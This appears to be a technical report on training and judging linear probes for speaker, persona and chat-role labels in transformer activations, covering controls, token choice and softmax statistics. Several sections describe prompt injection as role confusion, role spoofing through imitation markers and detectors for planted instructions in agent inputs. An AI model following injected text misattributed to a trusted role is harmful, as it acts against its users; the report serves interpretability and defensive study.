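# Linear probes for identity and role in transformer activations: permutation tests, layer sweeps and failed probes

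## What a linear probe reads from a transformer

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal state to find out whether that state predicts some property of the input. In this report, the network is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The properties are labels with three or more possible values that identify who is speaking or what role a piece of text plays, such as whether a sentence came from the user or a tool, or which of thirty personas a model has taken on. If a probe predicts these labels correctly on texts outside its training data, the internal state contains information about them. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, and judging its strength is the hardest part of using the method.

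### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in an embedding table, then passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part copies information between token positions, in most language models only from earlier positions to later ones. The other part, a small network usually called the MLP, works on each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector, so at any depth the vector equals the original vector plus everything the layers have added so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets layers pass information to one another.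 Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it.

An activation is the value of the residual stream at one token position and one layer. In the models that researchers probe most often, it consists of about 4,000 numbers. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) covers three typical models whose activations each have 4,096 numbers. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have 32 layers each, and Qwen3-8B has 36. Researchers usually count the embedding as layer 0, so the 28-layer model in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) has 29 depths to probe. With the embedding included, Llama-3.1-8B produces 200 × 33 = 6,600 activations for a 200-token message, or about 27 million numbers.

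Transformers differ in how many layers they have and how long their activations are. Qwen3-0.6B, the small model in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026), has 28 layers and 1,024 numbers per activation, while GPT-3 has 96 layers and the largest models have activations tens of thousands of numbers long. Studies also take activations from slightly different points. Many use the output of a whole layer, but *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) uses the vector inside the layer, after a normalisation step and just before the MLP.

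Attention lets an activation reflect only its own token and the tokens before it. Probing for roles makes sense because of this access to earlier text. The activation for a word in the middle of a long web page can contain information about the tag that opened the page hundreds of tokens earlier, even though the word itself would look the same anywhere.

### Training the probe

The researcher runs a set of labelled texts through the model and stores the activations from a chosen layer and position, each with its label. The model is frozen, so training the probe doesn't change the model's weights. For each class, the probe multiplies every number in the activation by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant. It predicts the class with the highest total, and the softmax function turns the totals into probabilities. With five classes and 4,096 numbers per activation, the probe has 20,485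 adjustable values, and training tunes them to make the predictions fit the labels as closely as possible.

The researcher then scores the probe on held-out data, meaning examples that were not used in training. This is necessary because a probe with 4,096 inputs can perfectly fit almost any labelling of a few thousand examples, even a random one, so its accuracy on the training data is not useful as evidence.

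*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple account of how a weighted sum could detect who wrote a message. Suppose the same text appears in a conversation twice, once as the assistant's message and once as the user's. The activation is *c* in the user's version and *c* + *u* in the assistant's, where *c* depends on the content and *u* is an offset that marks the message as the model's own. A weighted sum with weights *w* is then higher by *w · u* in the assistant's version, whatever the text is about. The sum separates the two roles if *w* lines up with *u*, but if *w · u* is near zero, a probe with those weights would miss the offset even though it is present. Training a probe is a search for weights that line up with *u*. Real activations also contain variation that fits neither term, which is one reason probes score below 100%.

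### Where the method came from, and why it is linear

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a survey of the method, traces probing to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on fixed word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. A year later, Shi, Padhi and Knight trained classifiers on the internal states of a translation network to see how much syntax it had learned. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) compares probing to multi-voxel pattern analysis, an earlier method from neuroscience in which a linear classifier decodes from a brain scan what the brain is representing at a given moment.

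The name "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), who compared their classifiers to thermometers that measure temperature at many places at once. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, they attached probes at different depths of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, and the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block.

Alain and Bengio concluded from that result that the information becomes easier to use with depth, since no layer can add information about the picture that the layer before it lacked. They compare a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as raw computer code. The code contains at least as much information, but only the photograph would help a person recognize a lion. A linear probe therefore measures how accessible a label is in a layer's activations.

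Elhage and colleagues point out that, apart from a normalisation step that mostly rescales the residual stream, every layer begins by applying a linear map to it. The next layer can therefore pick up in a single step whatever a linear probe can extract. What a probe can extract and what the model can use don't match exactly, because the layer goes on to process what it has picked up nonlinearly, and a model could store a label in a form that takes two steps to recover.

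A powerful classifier could also score well by working out the label for itself from simpler information in the activation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives the usual defence of linear probes, that they are too simple to learn the task on their own and so have to rely on what the state already encodes. Belinkov recounts a counterargument from Pimentel and colleagues, that the most complex probe available gives the best estimate of how much information the activations hold. That is a good reason to use a complex probe for estimating information. But in a chat, the tags in the input already settle which role every sentence has, so a strong enough classifier would succeed on the raw text, and its success on activations would reveal very little about the model.

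### Identity labels and role labels

An identity label names an individual, such as a persona, speaker, agent or story character. A role label names a function, such as system, user, assistant, tool or grammatical subject, though several papers call a persona a "role".

Chat roles are the most familiar case. A chat model receives a conversation as one stream of text, with tags marking whose turn each part is. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained linear probes to tell five such roles apart.

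In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 characters, such as a gamer and an oracle, and averaged the middle-layer activations over each character's answers. They studied the geometry of these averages and did not train a classifier, but a persona probe would also start from activations labelled by character.

In systems with several agents, the label a probe predicts may be the agent that gets the next job. *TRINITY* (2025) describes a small language model that coordinates larger ones. A linear classifier on the coordinator's activations predicted its choice of agent with 71.3% accuracy.

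Speaker labels come mostly from work on speech models, which are transformers that take in slices of sound instead of tokens. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) recovered the speaker's identity from the speech model wav2vec2 with 94.5% balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged across speakers). The score for speech sounds from the same model was 70.3%. Shen and colleagues warn against concluding that speaker identity is more important in the model than speech sounds, because a decoding score only measures whether information is available and the two scores share no common scale.

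Lists of entities are harder because the model has to keep several individuals apart. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) probed Qwen3-32B at layer 45 of 64, using 10,000 prompts that each describe eight characters. Each character has one of 15 traits. The probe, which combined several linear classifiers, predicted a character's trait almost perfectly from activations on the sentences about that character. It also predicted that trait well from activations on the sentences about the next character in the list.

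Grammatical roles are the oldest topic in the field. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, used sentences such as "the actor will see the chef" and trained separate probes to identify the subject, the verb and the object from the activation at the full stop. Subjects and objects came from a list of 77 occupations, so random guessing would be right about once in 77 tries. The probes reached high accuracy in all three language models. These labels mix identity and role, because each probe is trained for one role and its classes are individual words.

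### Decodable, computed, used

A good held-out score directly supports only the claim that the label is decodable, meaning that a stated kind of probe can predict it from the activations. The claims that the model computed the label and that it uses the label each need separate evidence.

A model computes a label if its trained layers do some work to produce it, rather than pass along something already present in the input. In *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), a probe for the identity of a name reaches 90% accuracy at layer 0, where the model has done almost no processing, so little of that accuracy is due to the model's computation. Even an untrained network can pass along a good deal of information. Alain and Bengio probed a small digit-recognition network before any training and found that its random layers alone reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

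Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, built their study around this distinction. Their labels concern who did what to whom. The embedding cannot supply these labels, since "the dog bit the child" and "the child bit the dog" look up the same set of vectors. In their largest model, a probe on the frozen layers scored 44.7 on F1, a measure of overlap between the predicted and correct answers, where 100 is perfect. The same probe on a model with random layers scored 26.1. The gap of 18.6 points is evidence that training added role information to the layers, though it is slightly weakened because both set-ups let the embedding adapt to the task. To check, they ran stricter probes layer by layer, which also found role information, with F1 between 10 and 26 on only 500 training examples.

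The third claim, that the model uses the label, means that its output would change if the information in the activation changed. In the clearest counterexample, from Bogdan and Lindsey, a character's trait can be decoded from the next character's sentences, but when asked whether anyone in the story is tall, the model answers from the tall character's own sentences and not from this second copy. (The copy does help with other questions, such as who came after whom.) Li and colleagues tested 25 open models and found that 13 represent their own messages differently from everyone else's, but six of those 13 cannot identify their own messages when asked. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) analyzed a probe for true and false statements and found that only about 12% of the features it weighted most were also among those that most affected the model's answer.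 Determining whether a model uses a label therefore requires an experiment that alters the activation.

### What to ask of a score

Belinkov asks whether a probe score of 87.8 is high or low. We can't tell from the number alone, and the same would be true of a probe for five chat roles that scored 62% on held-out text.

A probe's accuracy has to be judged against a baseline. An accuracy of 62% is well above the 20% expected from guessing among five equally common roles. But if 60% of the text comes from the assistant, a classifier that always answers "assistant" gets 60%, so the probe has barely improved on it. A classifier that uses only the input text is a tougher baseline. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) compares its probe with a classifier given only the facts in the prompt, because the prompt spells out each agent's persona. If that classifier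 had done equally well, the probe would have shown nothing about the activations beyond what was already in the prompt.

A probe's above-chance score is very unlikely to be luck if the test set has 5,000 independent examples. It could be luck if the test set is 5,000 tokens from ten conversations, since tokens from one conversation resemble each other and the effective sample size is closer to ten. Even when examples are independent, small samples give wide confidence intervals. One text classifier in *Multi-Level Analysis* scored 0.50 on a scale where 0.50 is guessing and 1 is perfect, with a 95% interval from 0.36 to 0.65, which is compatible with either no signal or a modest one.

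A probe's accuracy can depend on which layer it reads. A researcher who tries all 32 layers of a model and reports the best result has had 32 chances to get a good result by luck. The pattern across layers can also differ between closely related models. Shen and colleagues found that speaker identity becomes easier to decode towards the later layers of the basic wav2vec2, but harder in a version trained further to transcribe speech.

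If the probe had scored 21%, the network might still have represented the property. Early papers often took a low score as a sign that it did not, but a linear probe can miss part of what is there. In *TRINITY*, a classifier with curved boundaries predicted the coordinator's choice 77.6% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a linear one. *Understanding Large Language Models* gives two possible explanations for a truth probe that works in the early and middle layers and then declines: either the later layers have lost the information, or they hold it in a form that no linear classifier can separate. A score of 21% could have either explanation, or the researcher could have picked the wrong token position or used too few examples.

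## Choosing texts, labels and token positions

A probe can use any difference between the classes that appears in its training activations, and in ordinary chat logs the classes differ in several ways at once. User messages carry the user tag, but they are also short, often contain questions and come before the assistant's replies. Tool outputs carry the tool tag and tend to look like code or data. If a probe trained on such logs predicts the right role for 95% of held-out tokens, it could be using the tag, the writing style, the position or the topic. Testing on held-out messages from the same logs can't distinguish these explanations, because the same correlations hold there.

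The problem also arises when each class comes from its own collection of texts. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* describes work by Fomin (2026) in which probes relied on which dataset a text came from and did much worse on a dataset left out of their training data. To find out what a probe detects, a researcher has to build texts in which only the label varies.

### Shortcuts in the model itself

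The same ambiguity arises when language models are trained. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 examples to treat the system message as an instruction and the user message as data. They then swapped the contents of the two messages. A model that tracked roles would have changed its output, but this one's output mostly stayed the same. It had learned to recognise instructions by the type of task they described.

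Wang and colleagues reduced this shortcut by adding swapped examples to the training data, but then found that the model also relied on how close the instruction was to the start of the prompt. In one test, the system message was an instruction to say whether the user's message contained a password. The model answered correctly every time, but its accuracy fell below 50% when the researchers put a few general sentences before the instruction. Those sentences changed the prompt's meaning as well as the instruction's distance from the start, so Wang and colleagues ran two more experiments to isolate distance. They inserted blank tokens in one, and in the other they kept the text the same and changed only the position numbers that the model receives with each token. In both, the model gradually stopped treating the system message as an instruction as the distance grew.

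These experiments measured behaviour and used no probes, but their results matter for probe training. In a model like this, whether text is treated as system text depends partly on how near it is to the beginning. A probe for the system role could therefore score well by reading distance from the start, and its accuracy would not show this.

### The same passage in five roles

The role probes in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* are the most careful attempt so far to separate the tag from everything else in the text. For each model, Ye and colleagues sampled 250 passages of 1,024 tokens from C4 and Dolma3, two large text collections used to train language models. The passages contained no chats or instructions, so none had a natural role. Ye and colleagues put each passage in the tags for five roles in turn: system, user, reasoning (the working that some models write before they answer),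 assistant and tool. This produced 1,250 sequences, or about 1.28 million tokens. Because the five versions of a passage have identical words, topic and style can't help the probe tell the roles apart.

Token position was harder to control. Many reasoning models put a block of reasoning inside the assistant's turn, before the final answer. If that block had been empty or fixed in length, a probe could have identified assistant text by its distance from the reasoning tag. The researchers therefore filled the block with random text of varying length. This filler pushed the assistant passages later in the sequence, so they added matching filler to the start of the sequences for the other roles. They discarded the activations on all filler inside the reasoning block.

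Ye and colleagues also excluded the tag tokens. A tag's own embedding identifies the role, so a probe trained on it would only detect which tag was in the input. The words of the passage can receive information about the role only through attention to the tag. Ye and colleagues counted everything the chat format requires as part of the tag, including line breaks and role names, so they excluded these tokens too.

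Ye and colleagues used a probe only if it had high accuracy on held-out neutral passages and could identify roles in real conversations, which it had never seen in training. They report that all their probes passed, but they give no accuracy figure for the neutral passages and no threshold for "high". A probe that responded only to style would pass the real-conversation test, because style and tag agree in a correctly tagged conversation.

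The paper contains no shuffled-label test of the role probes. Its only shuffled-label control is for a separate regression that predicts whether a model will follow the user's instruction when it conflicts with the system's. For the role probes, the paper relies on agreement between their scores and the model's later behaviour. With 250 passages and five equally common classes, a high score is unlikely to be luck, so the missing accuracy figure is a bigger gap than the missing shuffled-label test. A shuffled-label test also wouldn't show what the probes respond to in text other than the neutral passages, which is the main question about them.

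### Moving the probe to real conversations

Ye and colleagues first applied the probes to a short conversation about growing tomatoes, with two user questions and replies from gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They prepared three versions of it, one with the correct tags, one with no tags, and one with a single pair of user tags around everything. According to a co-author who posts online as charlescye, they ran each version through the model in one pass, so every token had its full context. The table gives the average probability the probe assigned to each piece of text's original role.

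| Original role of the text | Correct tags | No tags | All in user tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| Assistant answer | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| User message | 74% | 75% | 82% |

Removing the tags barely changed the scores, even though the probe was trained only on the effect of tags. Wrong tags also made little difference. When the whole conversation was wrapped in user tags, the reasoning text scored only 2% on the user role.

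One conversation in one model is weak evidence, and gpt-oss-20b was a favourable choice. *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) notes that this model separates all the roles unusually well. Every model the paper tested separated user from assistant text, but fewer had a linearly separable reasoning role.

The larger test used 200 conversations and four models. Ye and colleagues kept the human messages and had each model write its own replies, so the assistant text would match that model's style. They compared scores under correct tags with scores when tool tags surrounded the whole conversation.

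| Model | User score of user text, in user tags | User score of user text, in tool tags | Tool score of user text, in tool tags | Assistant score of assistant text, in assistant tags | Assistant score of assistant text, in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% | 96.8% | 85.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% | 99.8% | 97.6% |
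| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% | 92.7% | 90.4% |

The user scores in tool tags stayed above 75%, when they would have been close to zero if the probe had followed the tag. The tag did have an effect, which looks smaller than it was because the percentages are near the top of the scale. For user text in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average user score was about 20 times the average tool score in user tags (83.6% against 4.1%), but only about four times in tool tags. In all four models, the tag moved the scores toward the tagged role without changing which role scored highest.

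### One feature or two?

Ye and colleagues conclude that the model does not represent text tagged as reasoning separately from text that sounds like reasoning. In their view, both activate one feature that marks the text as the model's own reasoning. A footnote weakens this to "same up to overlapping linear projections", and the scores support only the weaker claim.

The alternative is that the model has separate features for tag and style, and the probe responds to both. Training on neutral passages finds a direction that separates the tags, but it doesn't show how conversational style affects the score along that direction, because none of the passages are conversational. Suppose the reasoning tag moves an activation by 1 unit along one axis, while reasoning style moves it by 1.2 units along the same axis and by 2.75 units along a second, perpendicular axis. A probe trained on neutral passages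 puts its weight on the first axis. In a real conversation, its score rises by 1 for the tag and by 1.2 for the style, so untagged reasoning scores slightly higher than a web page with a reasoning tag. The two features are still distinct, because a different weighted sum, the first axis minus 0.44 times the second, would respond to the tag and barely to the style.

The same gap appears in the paper's experiment on position. Ye and colleagues took 200 conversations, removed the tags, scrambled the order of the turns and inserted a correctly tagged system prompt at token 100. Untagged text near the start scored close to 100% on the system role, while the real system prompt scored about 5%. They infer that the model treats early position as a sign of system text. This may well be right, and it fits the behaviour Wang and colleagues found. But the probe's scores could still depend on position,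 because equalising position across the classes only stops the probe from gaining anything by using it in training.

One way to decide between the readings is to vary tag and style independently. A researcher could take texts in user style, reasoning style and assistant style, wrap each in every tag, and train a probe to predict the tag. If the probe succeeded on held-out texts of every style, the model would have to represent the tag separately from the style. The four-model results already provide some evidence for this, since changing the tag around the same text shifted the scores in every model. If no linear probe could predict the tag across styles, the single-feature reading would become much more plausible.

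charlescye, one of the authors, describes the probe directions as "downstream measurements of the internal role feature" and not as the vector that causes the model's behaviour, which also suggests a modest reading of the probes. Early attempts to change behaviour by adding these directions to the activations looked good but were not robust. The role scores predict what the model does next, but that could be true whether the directions cause the behaviour or only measure the role feature.

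Some of the best evidence that models misjudge roles comes from a test that doesn't use a probe. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) showed models a conversation and asked whether the message containing a certain snippet was a tool result. In one dataset, the content was misleading because a single message contained text from several roles. In the other, the messages held random web text, which gives no clue to the sender, so only imitation markers in the text were misleading. Qwen3.5-27B answered correctly on 100% of the unaltered conversations and 0% of those with misleading content, so its confusion about roles is not just an artifact of probing.

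Other models behaved differently. Imitation markers caused errors in Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content rarely did. GPT-5.4 made more errors in response to misleading content than to markers. Edelman and colleagues warn that the results depend on how they worded the question. Even so, style seems to outweigh the tag only in some models.

Edelman and colleagues also trained their own role probes, using more strictly matched content. They filled whole conversations with random tokens, so the text had no topic or style, and trained the probes to tell tool messages from user and assistant messages. At false-alarm rates below 1%, these probes detected misattributed text better than the best of more than 100 probes based on Ye and colleagues' design.

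It is hard to say which change made the difference. The new probes were trained on 86,650 conversations instead of 250 documents, with random tokens instead of web text and many turns instead of one message. My guess is that the turns matter most, because a probe trained on single messages can succeed by detecting that a tool tag occurred somewhere earlier. In a long conversation every kind of tag has occurred earlier, so the probe has to detect which came last.

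### A control label on the same activations

You can also check a probe by training a second one on the same activations with a different label. Enouen and Galhotra did this in *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026), a study of how models keep track of items in a list. Each prompt contained 20 statements of the form "the hat is in Box C". The probe read the activation at the box letter and predicted the statement's place in the list, from first to twentieth. Guessing would be right 5% of the time.

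The control probe predicted which of 82 objects was in the box, so chance accuracy was about 1.2%. Enouen and Galhotra shuffled the objects between prompts so that neither the object nor the position helped predict the other. They trained on 1,000 prompts, tested on 1,000 others and repeated the procedure eight times with new prompts.

The aim was to compare three small models that receive position information differently. The first applies it in every layer, and every layer can attend to the whole text. The second also applies it in every layer, but half the layers can attend only to the nearest 128 tokens. The third has the same attention limits but applies position information only in the limited layers. The table shows results for the versions trained on texts of up to 16,000 tokens.

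| Model | Place in the list (20 classes) | Object (82 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Position information everywhere, full view | 94.8% | 99.0% |
| Position information everywhere, half the layers narrow | 91.6% | 98.8% |
| Position information in narrow layers only | 82.7% | 99.4% |

Accuracy on the place in the list fell by 12.1 points from the first model to the last, while accuracy on the object, which served as the control, stayed the same. This makes it unlikely that the last model's activations were harder to read in general. The control is imperfect because the object stands only a few words before the box letter, whereas the place in the list depends on everything that came before. The control's 99% accuracy could also hide a mild general decline.

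The label is also ambiguous. All 20 statements follow one template, so the third box letter falls at nearly the same token in every prompt. A probe that seems to detect "third in the list" could be detecting "about 20 tokens from the start". This matters little for Enouen and Galhotra, who set out to study position information of any kind. A researcher who wanted to show that a model counts speakers or agents would need statements of varying length, so that token position didn't predict place in the list.

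### Which token to read

The researcher must also choose which tokens' activations to use. The main options are to use one token, treat every token as a separate example, or combine the tokens into one vector or score.

The simplest choice is to read the last token. In a model that attends only backwards, only the last token can draw on the whole text, and using one token per text means no two examples come from the same text. But the last token may have little to do with the label. In a chat prompt, it is often part of the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where the model is about to generate a reply. If a probe for the speaker of an earlier message fails there, the model may still have represented the speaker at the tokens of that message. A successful probe, in turn, doesn't establish that the activation belongs to the individual in the label, since Bogdan and Lindsey could decode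 a character's trait from the sentences about the next character.

Sometimes the task determines which token to probe, as with the box letter. This works well if the token appears once per item and is the same in every class. If it differs between classes, the probe can separate them by token identity alone.

Ye and colleagues treated every token of the passage as an example. This suits role labels, which apply to each token of a message, and it lets the researcher follow the score through a text. They found that when reasoning-style text sits inside a user message, its reasoning score starts low and climbs over the following tokens, so probing only the beginning would give a different result from probing only the end. However, tokens from one passage are not independent examples, so all versions of a passage have to go in the same set, either training or test.

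Averaging activations over tokens, as Lu, Gallagher and colleagues did for their characters, smooths out the content of single words and gives one example per text. A linear probe's class totals at the average activation equal the average of its class totals at the single tokens, but this doesn't hold for the probabilities after softmax. Suppose a message has two tokens and a probe has two classes, and the total for "user" is 10 higher than the total for "tool" at one token and 2 lower at the other. The probabilities of "user" are nearly 100% and 12%, which average to 56%. If we average the activations first, the total for "user" is 4 higher and its probability is 98%. Papers that report an average role score should therefore state whether they averaged activations or probabilities.

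Averages also hide short passages. If 20 tokens of a 1,000-token web page have an unusual role score, they make up only 2% of the mean. Edelman and colleagues wanted to find such passages, so they scored each tool message by its highest-scoring token. This is sensible for detection, but longer messages tend to have higher maximums because they have more chances to contain an extreme token. The researcher therefore has to compare messages of similar length or account for length when setting the threshold.

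A probe's input can also combine tokens in several ways at once. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) examines a yes/no probe for instructions planted in the input of an agent that operates a computer. For each step, the probe's input joined 30 vectors of 3,584 numbers, taken from several points in the network and pooled over tokens in several ways. Each example therefore had 107,520 numbers, and the training data came from 48 runs of the agent. The AUC in the title is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. The AUC was 0.489 when the probe compared real planted instructions with a scrambled control, which shows that it hadn't detected the meaning of the instructions.

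No token position is best for every label, and comparisons between published probes rarely isolate the effect of position. The five detectors in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* read from different places, but their designers also trained them to detect different things, and the paper attributes much of the difference in their results to this difference in training. A researcher can measure the effect of token position by keeping the texts, labels and probe fixed and changing only the position.

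### Names written in the prompt

None of these choices rules out the possibility that a persona probe detects only the persona's name. The prompt usually contains that name, as in "You are a pirate", and attention can carry the word to every later token. A probe that picks out the pirate from 30 personas may therefore have found only the word "pirate", copied from the prompt.

The layer-0 result in *Deneb-Vritra* is an example of this. The model in that study chooses between options, each with a name and a description, and the probe read a marker token in front of each option. The marker is always the same token, so information about the name must have reached it from the neighbouring words through attention.

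Persona researchers could borrow a design from the same study. In 951 questions, Khan and colleagues paired each option's name with another option's description, so that the correct name and the correct description pointed to different answers. The released model chose the option with the correct name 52.7% of the time and the option with the correct description 29.8% of the time. For personas, a researcher could swap the descriptions of "the pirate" and "the librarian". If the probe's predictions follow the names, the probe relies on the names rather than the descriptions.

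Replacing the names with neutral labels such as "Persona A" helps less if each label always goes with the same description, because the probe can then learn the label instead, so the labels have to change from prompt to prompt. Even when the prompt contains no usable name, the model's answers may reveal the persona. A pirate persona, for example, is easy to recognise from its wording alone. A surface-text baseline therefore has to include the answer, up to the token where the probe reads the activations.

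## Fitting and scoring a probe with many classes

After choosing the texts, labels and token positions, a researcher uses ordinary statistics to fit a classifier to some of the activations and score it on others. But an activation has thousands of entries and the labels may have dozens of values, so a careless fit can look perfect and a high score can mean very little.

### The softmax model

The usual linear probe is multinomial logistic regression, which many papers call softmax regression. Let *x* be an activation with *d* entries, and let there be *K* classes. For each class *k*, the probe has a vector of *d* weights, *w*ₖ, and a constant, *b*ₖ. The total for that class is

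*z*ₖ = *w*ₖ · *x* + *b*ₖ

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The softmax function then gives the probability of class *k*,

P(*k* | *x*) = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

where exp is the exponential function and the sum runs over all *K* classes.

Suppose a probe for five chat roles produces totals of 0 for system, 3 for user, 1 for reasoning, 2 for assistant and 0 for tool. The exponentials are 1, 20.1, 2.7, 7.4 and 1, which add up to 32.2. The probability of "user" is therefore 20.1/32.2, or 62%, and "assistant" comes second with 23%.

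Training adjusts the weights and constants to make the correct labels of the training examples as probable as possible. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, show that this amounts to minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of its correct class. If the text in the example came from the user, the loss is 0.47. If it came from a tool, the loss is 3.47, so a confident mistake adds far more to the loss than a correct but uncertain answer. The loss is convex in the weights, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't also the global minimum. Two researchers with the same data and settings should therefore end up with the same probe, which isn't true of a neural network.

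Most studies add an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights. The quantity to minimise becomes

−Σᵢ log P(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) + (1 / 2*C*) Σₖ ‖*w*ₖ‖²

where *i* runs over the training examples, *y*ᵢ is the correct class of example *i*, and ‖*w*ₖ‖² is the sum of the squared weights for class *k*. The number *C* sets the balance, and a larger *C* means a weaker penalty. In scikit-learn's *sklearn.linear_model.LogisticRegression*, a widely used Python implementation, *C* is 1 unless the researcher changes it.

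If some set of weights classifies every training example correctly, there is no best set without a penalty, because doubling the weights and constants always pushes the probability of each correct class closer to 1 and lowers the loss. The penalty also removes an ambiguity, since adding the same vector to all the weight vectors changes every total equally and leaves the probabilities the same. Jurafsky and Martin's description of each weight vector as a prototype of its class is helpful, but only the differences between the vectors affect the prediction.

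### The regions a softmax probe can draw

The probe switches from "user" to "tool" where the two totals are equal. Both totals are linear in *x*, so these points form a flat surface. A class's region contains the points that lie on its side of all its boundaries.

Bishop proves in *Linear Models for Classification* that each of these regions is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in a region stays inside it. Suppose the probe assigns two activations, *a* and *b*, to "user". Any point between them equals λ*a* + (1 − λ)*b* for some λ from 0 to 1. Because the totals are linear, each class's total at that point is the same mixture of its totals at *a* and *b*. "User" has a higher total than "tool" at both ends, so it also has a higher total in between. The same argument applies to every other class, so the probe assigns the point to "user" as well.

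Because the region a softmax probe assigns to each class is convex, no softmax probe can classify all the activations correctly if one role forms two clusters with another role's cluster between them. (XOR-shaped classes are the standard example, and a later section describes a test for them.) A softmax probe can still separate a class that lies between two other classes. For example, if three classes lie on a line at −1, 0 and +1, the totals −2*x*, 1 and 2*x* give each class the highest total at its own point.

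| Position *x* | Left class (−2*x*) | Middle class (1) | Right class (2*x*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | **2** | 1 | −2 |
| 0 | 0 | **1** | 0 |
| +1 | −2 | 1 | **2** |

The highest total is correct at all three points. A separate yes/no linear classifier for the middle class cannot be correct at all three, because its single total, *wx* + *b*, would have to be positive at 0 and negative at −1 and +1. This requires *b* > 0, *b* − *w* < 0 and *b* + *w* < 0, but adding the last two gives 2*b* < 0, which contradicts the first.

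The middle class wins at 0 only because of its constant. Without constants, its total would be 0 everywhere, and one of the other two totals, −2*x* or 2*x*, would always be at least 0. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) gives the general rule that, without constants, a class can never win if its weight vector lies in the interior of the convex hull of the other weight vectors. In earlier work that the paper discusses, this problem began to fade as the number of dimensions rose to 200, so it should rarely affect probes on activations of 4,096 numbers, though including the constants has no drawback.

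Some researchers use one-versus-rest, which trains one yes/no classifier per class and chooses the class whose classifier is most confident. Scikit-learn's *Decision Boundaries of Multinomial and One-vs-Rest Logistic Regression* compares this method with a softmax model on 1,000 points from three overlapping clusters, one of them roughly between the other two. The softmax model classifies 99.5% of the training points correctly, and one-versus-rest classifies 97.6% correctly. The gap is small because the classifiers for the two outer clusters identify most of their own points, which leaves the middle class as the default for the rest.

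A single yes/no probe can fail on activations that a three-way probe would separate easily. For example, a probe for "assistant or not" could fail if the activations for assistant text lay between those for user text and tool text. So a failed yes/no probe for one role is poor evidence that the roles aren't linearly decodable.

### Why training accuracy is worthless

A class total on a 4,096-number activation has 4,097 adjustable values, counting the constant. With 4,097 training examples or fewer, a researcher can solve linear equations for weights and constants that produce any desired totals on every example, unless the activations happen to be affinely dependent. In particular, the researcher can give each example a total of 1 for its labelled class and 0 for all the others. This works for any number of classes and any labels, including random ones.

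The problem doesn't stop at 4,097 examples. Cover worked out in 1965 how many of the possible two-class labellings of a set of points a linear classifier can fit perfectly. *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, a set of notes on his result, gives an approximation for the share of labellings that are separable when there are *p* points and *N* adjustable values:

½ [1 + erf(*N*√(2/*p*) − √(*p*/2))]

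Here erf is the error function, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. With *N* = 4,097, the share is still about 98% at 8,000 examples, falls to one half at 8,194 (2*N*), and is practically zero by 9,000. A probe that perfectly separates two classes on 8,000 training activations would therefore probably have done so with random labels too. With more examples, perfect separation is harder to reach, but the training score still mixes real structure with memorised noise in unknown proportions.

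### Choosing the scaling and the penalty

Before fitting, researchers usually standardise the activations by subtracting each entry's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise the penalty, which discourages large weights, would suppress entries with small values merely because they need large weights to have any effect. The scale of activations also varies between models. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* reports average activation lengths of 22.7 in Mistral-7B, 39.6 in Llama-3.1-8B and 783.2 in Qwen3-8B. On unscaled activations, *C* = 1 would be a far weaker penalty in Qwen than in Mistral.

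The means and standard deviations used for scaling have to come from the training data alone, and the researcher then applies them to the held-out data. Breaking this rule usually does little harm, since scaling doesn't use the labels. But a researcher who chooses the penalty by trying eight values of *C* and reporting the best held-out score has used the test labels to build the probe.

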